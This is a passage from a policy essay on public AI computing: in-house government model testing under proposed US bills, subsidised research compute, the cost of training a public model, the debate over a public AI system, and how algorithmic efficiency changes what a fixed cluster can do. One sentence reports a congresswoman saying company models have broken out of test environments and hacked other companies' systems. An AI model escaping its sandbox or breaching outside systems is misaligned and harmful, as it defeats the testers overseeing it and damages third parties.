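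The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. The models could stay on the companies' hardware, so the government would not need to buy a cluster large enough to run them, and nobody could steal them in transit. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares a similar idea to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons makers' factories.

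The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing programme in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories have large computers and long experience handling secrets, but they would need the right chips for each new model, which the spy agencies lacked in 2026.

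Evaluators inside a company depend on it for computing time, and the company could learn which questions they ask and train its next model to do well on them. Some questions, such as those about nuclear weapons design, are also too sensitive to show to a company. A government machine like Venado is better for these, and it may also be safer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, as saying that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A cluster with no internet connection would make that much harder.

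All these arrangements need people who know how to test models. The main American body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that compulsory testing would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Washington Examiner defends licensed private testers, arguing that nobody yet knows how to tell when a model has been tested enough. That is true, but government evaluators could also help develop better tests, and their experiments would be a good use of public GPUs.

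For closed models, a legal right of access would probably improve safety testing more than a large cluster would. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed. Britain took slightly longer than that to open Isambard-AI, so if Congress funded a modest cluster for sensitive tests when it passed the act, the cluster could be ready soon after the evaluators started work.

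### Scientific research as a public good

Nagar and Eaves make the main economic case for giving researchers free computing. They start from the idea of public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person can use without leaving less for others. A university that discovers how a protein works cannot charge everyone who later benefits, so it earns too little from the discovery to pay for the research. Governments have long covered the gap with grants. Nagar and Eaves argue that such research now also depends on computing power, and that universities cannot afford enough of it.

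The argument is a convincing case for subsidy. It is less helpful in deciding how to provide the computing, since a government could give universities money to rent GPUs when they need them. Reserving GPUs in advance becomes worthwhile if they are likely to sell out.

Public bodies can also use this argument to decide who should get free computing time. A laboratory that publishes its results and models creates a public good, whereas a start-up that sells its model mostly does not. Nagar and Eaves ask whether public computing should serve start-ups at all, and note that those in the United States can often find private money. Charging start-ups while giving researchers computing time for free would fit their reasoning.

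Two of the examples cited, AlphaFold 2 and MatterGen, complicate the case for public computing power because they came from companies. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and Microsoft's MatterGen designs new materials, so companies do sometimes produce scientific tools that everyone can use. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, largely with public money, and deposited in an open database. A government that wants more results like it may do better to spend part of its computing budget on collecting data in fields that lack such a database.

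Public institutions have an advantage in data. Los Alamos notes that scientific facilities at the American national laboratories produce data that exists nowhere else. Somebody still has to clean that data and adapt the software before a GPU is useful. The average project on Isambard-AI needs only five or six GPUs, so many research groups would probably gain more from a good engineer than from another hundred GPUs.

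### Training a public model

A public model is one that a government pays for and that public bodies can run and change as they like. How much computing it takes depends on how good it has to be. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, which he co-founded, used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), whose forum post *backslashN's Shortform* cites a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes the later stages of training. It does not cover every model, and the largest may well have needed more.

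An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, 10^26 operations take 69 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months, which is too long, but JUPITER's 24,000 chips could do it in four months. Renting the GPUs at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $163 million. By the same arithmetic, SK Telecom's main run for A.X K1 used about 4 per cent as much computing.

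At least one public machine in Europe is large enough, on paper, to train a model on the scale of many commercial ones. Hardly any government has tried, partly because the machine's operators would have to turn away nearly all other users for months, and partly because the final training run is only a small part of the work. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Much of that computing power goes to serving customers, but a great deal also goes to experiments its researchers run to learn how to train the next model. A government that budgeted only for the final run would be relying on methods that other people had tested and published.

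A government training its own model would also need people who could carry out the training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which depend on skilled people. It gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented with about as much data and computing power as others already had. A government with a large cluster and few experienced researchers would probably produce an expensive model that nobody preferred to the free ones.

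### The dispute over a public AI system

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argues that the United States should build its own AI system. The paper, like Dodge's plan for a public cloud, comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build more data centres, train and run models on them, organise public data for this purpose and hire many more AI experts. They also want it to regulate the leading AI companies much as governments regulate railways and electricity suppliers.

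Sitaraman and Pascal's best argument is that a government that relies on a few companies has to accept their prices and conditions, and that a company might withhold an important service because its leaders disagree with a policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. They add that government experts would help even when the government bought from companies, because the experts could tell a good offer from a bad one. Companies would also have to offer better terms if the government could do the work itself.

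Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked in government supercomputing and now works in the AI infrastructure business, disagrees with nearly all of this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He regards staff as the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public workforce to be cheaper because it would believe in its mission, but Lockwood thinks the government would have to pay AI experts more than the president to compete with industry. Even then, he thinks many would dislike the slow decisions and bureaucracy. He considers it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to train frontier models in parallel with the largest companies, and would rather the government worked with those companies.

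Lockwood also objects that the Vanderbilt paper ignores what already works. The Energy Department and the NSF have provided national supercomputers for decades through contractors and manufacturers such as IBM, and much of the software behind AI is open for anyone to use and improve. Venado supports his point, since a public laboratory chose the work and controlled the machine, while Nvidia supplied the chips and OpenAI the model.

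Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld an important product over a political or policy difference, and doubted that a successful one would. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon counts against his view on independence, because it showed that a company may refuse the government's terms. In this case, the company's terms were arguably better for the public. But Anthropic did not cut off the NSA, so the dispute was not quite what Sitaraman and Pascal feared.

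Lockwood also rejects the idea that companies neglect public problems, arguing that hunger and disease are bad for business. This overlooks the difficulty with public goods. A company may want a healthier population, but if it cannot charge for most of the benefit, it will usually spend its money on something else. Lockwood argues more convincingly that most of the cost of a public AI system would go on data centres and general-purpose models, while a tool that helped veterans claim their benefits would be fairly cheap to build on an existing model. A government can therefore meet many public needs without repeating what industry has done.

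Cost is a weaker objection than it was when Lockwood wrote, because a training run of 10^26 operations now costs less than Isambard-AI did, but his point about staff remains strong. Governments could sensibly respond to both sides by keeping a team that can adapt and run open-weight models on public machines. That would give them a fallback if a supplier refuses their terms, at a small fraction of the cost of competing at the frontier. The open model will usually be worse than the best closed one and may not be good enough for a spy agency, but it would be good enough for many ministries.

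### What a fixed cluster can do after two years

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate it would improve 36-fold in two years, so by July 2027 Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could train a model that would have needed about 196,000 such chips, roughly the number in Colossus, when Isambard-AI opened in July 2025.

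The same rate makes catching up with an existing model much easier. A model that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take 1.9 million GPU-hours two years later, which Isambard-AI could supply in about 15 days.

However, companies benefit from better methods too, and they keep buying chips. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost 11-fold in two years. Isambard-AI would then be able to do far more than before, but it would fall from about one thirty-seventh of the leading site's chip count to the equivalent of about one four-hundredth.

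A public cluster may not get the full 36-fold gain either, because companies keep many of their methods secret. If public researchers learned of each improvement six months late, after two years they would have only 18 months' worth, a gain of about 15-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many new methods help a great deal in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, the same method improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. An estimate based on frontier models could therefore be too optimistic for a university group with a few dozen GPUs.

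More chips also help companies find the next improvement. Kaplan believes better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do, yet he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need GPUs to test their ideas for better algorithms. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. A company with a hundred times as many GPUs as a public laboratory would have the same advantage.

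Whether this matters depends on what the cluster is for. A hospital that wants to detect eye disease benefits from every improvement in efficiency and does not need to match the frontier. Rapid progress is a reason for it to buy fewer GPUs, since the same work will need far fewer in two years. It can also be a reason to wait, though patients would go without the tool in the meantime. An institute that tests the newest models gains much less from efficiency, because each model may need new hardware and more computing per test. It needs regular hardware replacements or a right to use the model developers' machines.

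Greater efficiency in training also makes a public cluster riskier to share. backslashN raises the concern that small, unmonitored clusters will soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. By late 2028, an award of 1.4 million GPU-hours, the largest in Isambard-AI's 2026 open call, could be nearly enough to reproduce a model that took 10^26 operations to train in December 2026, if the methods had become public by then. The operator would have to examine applicants' training plans more closely, even if they asked for no more hours than before.
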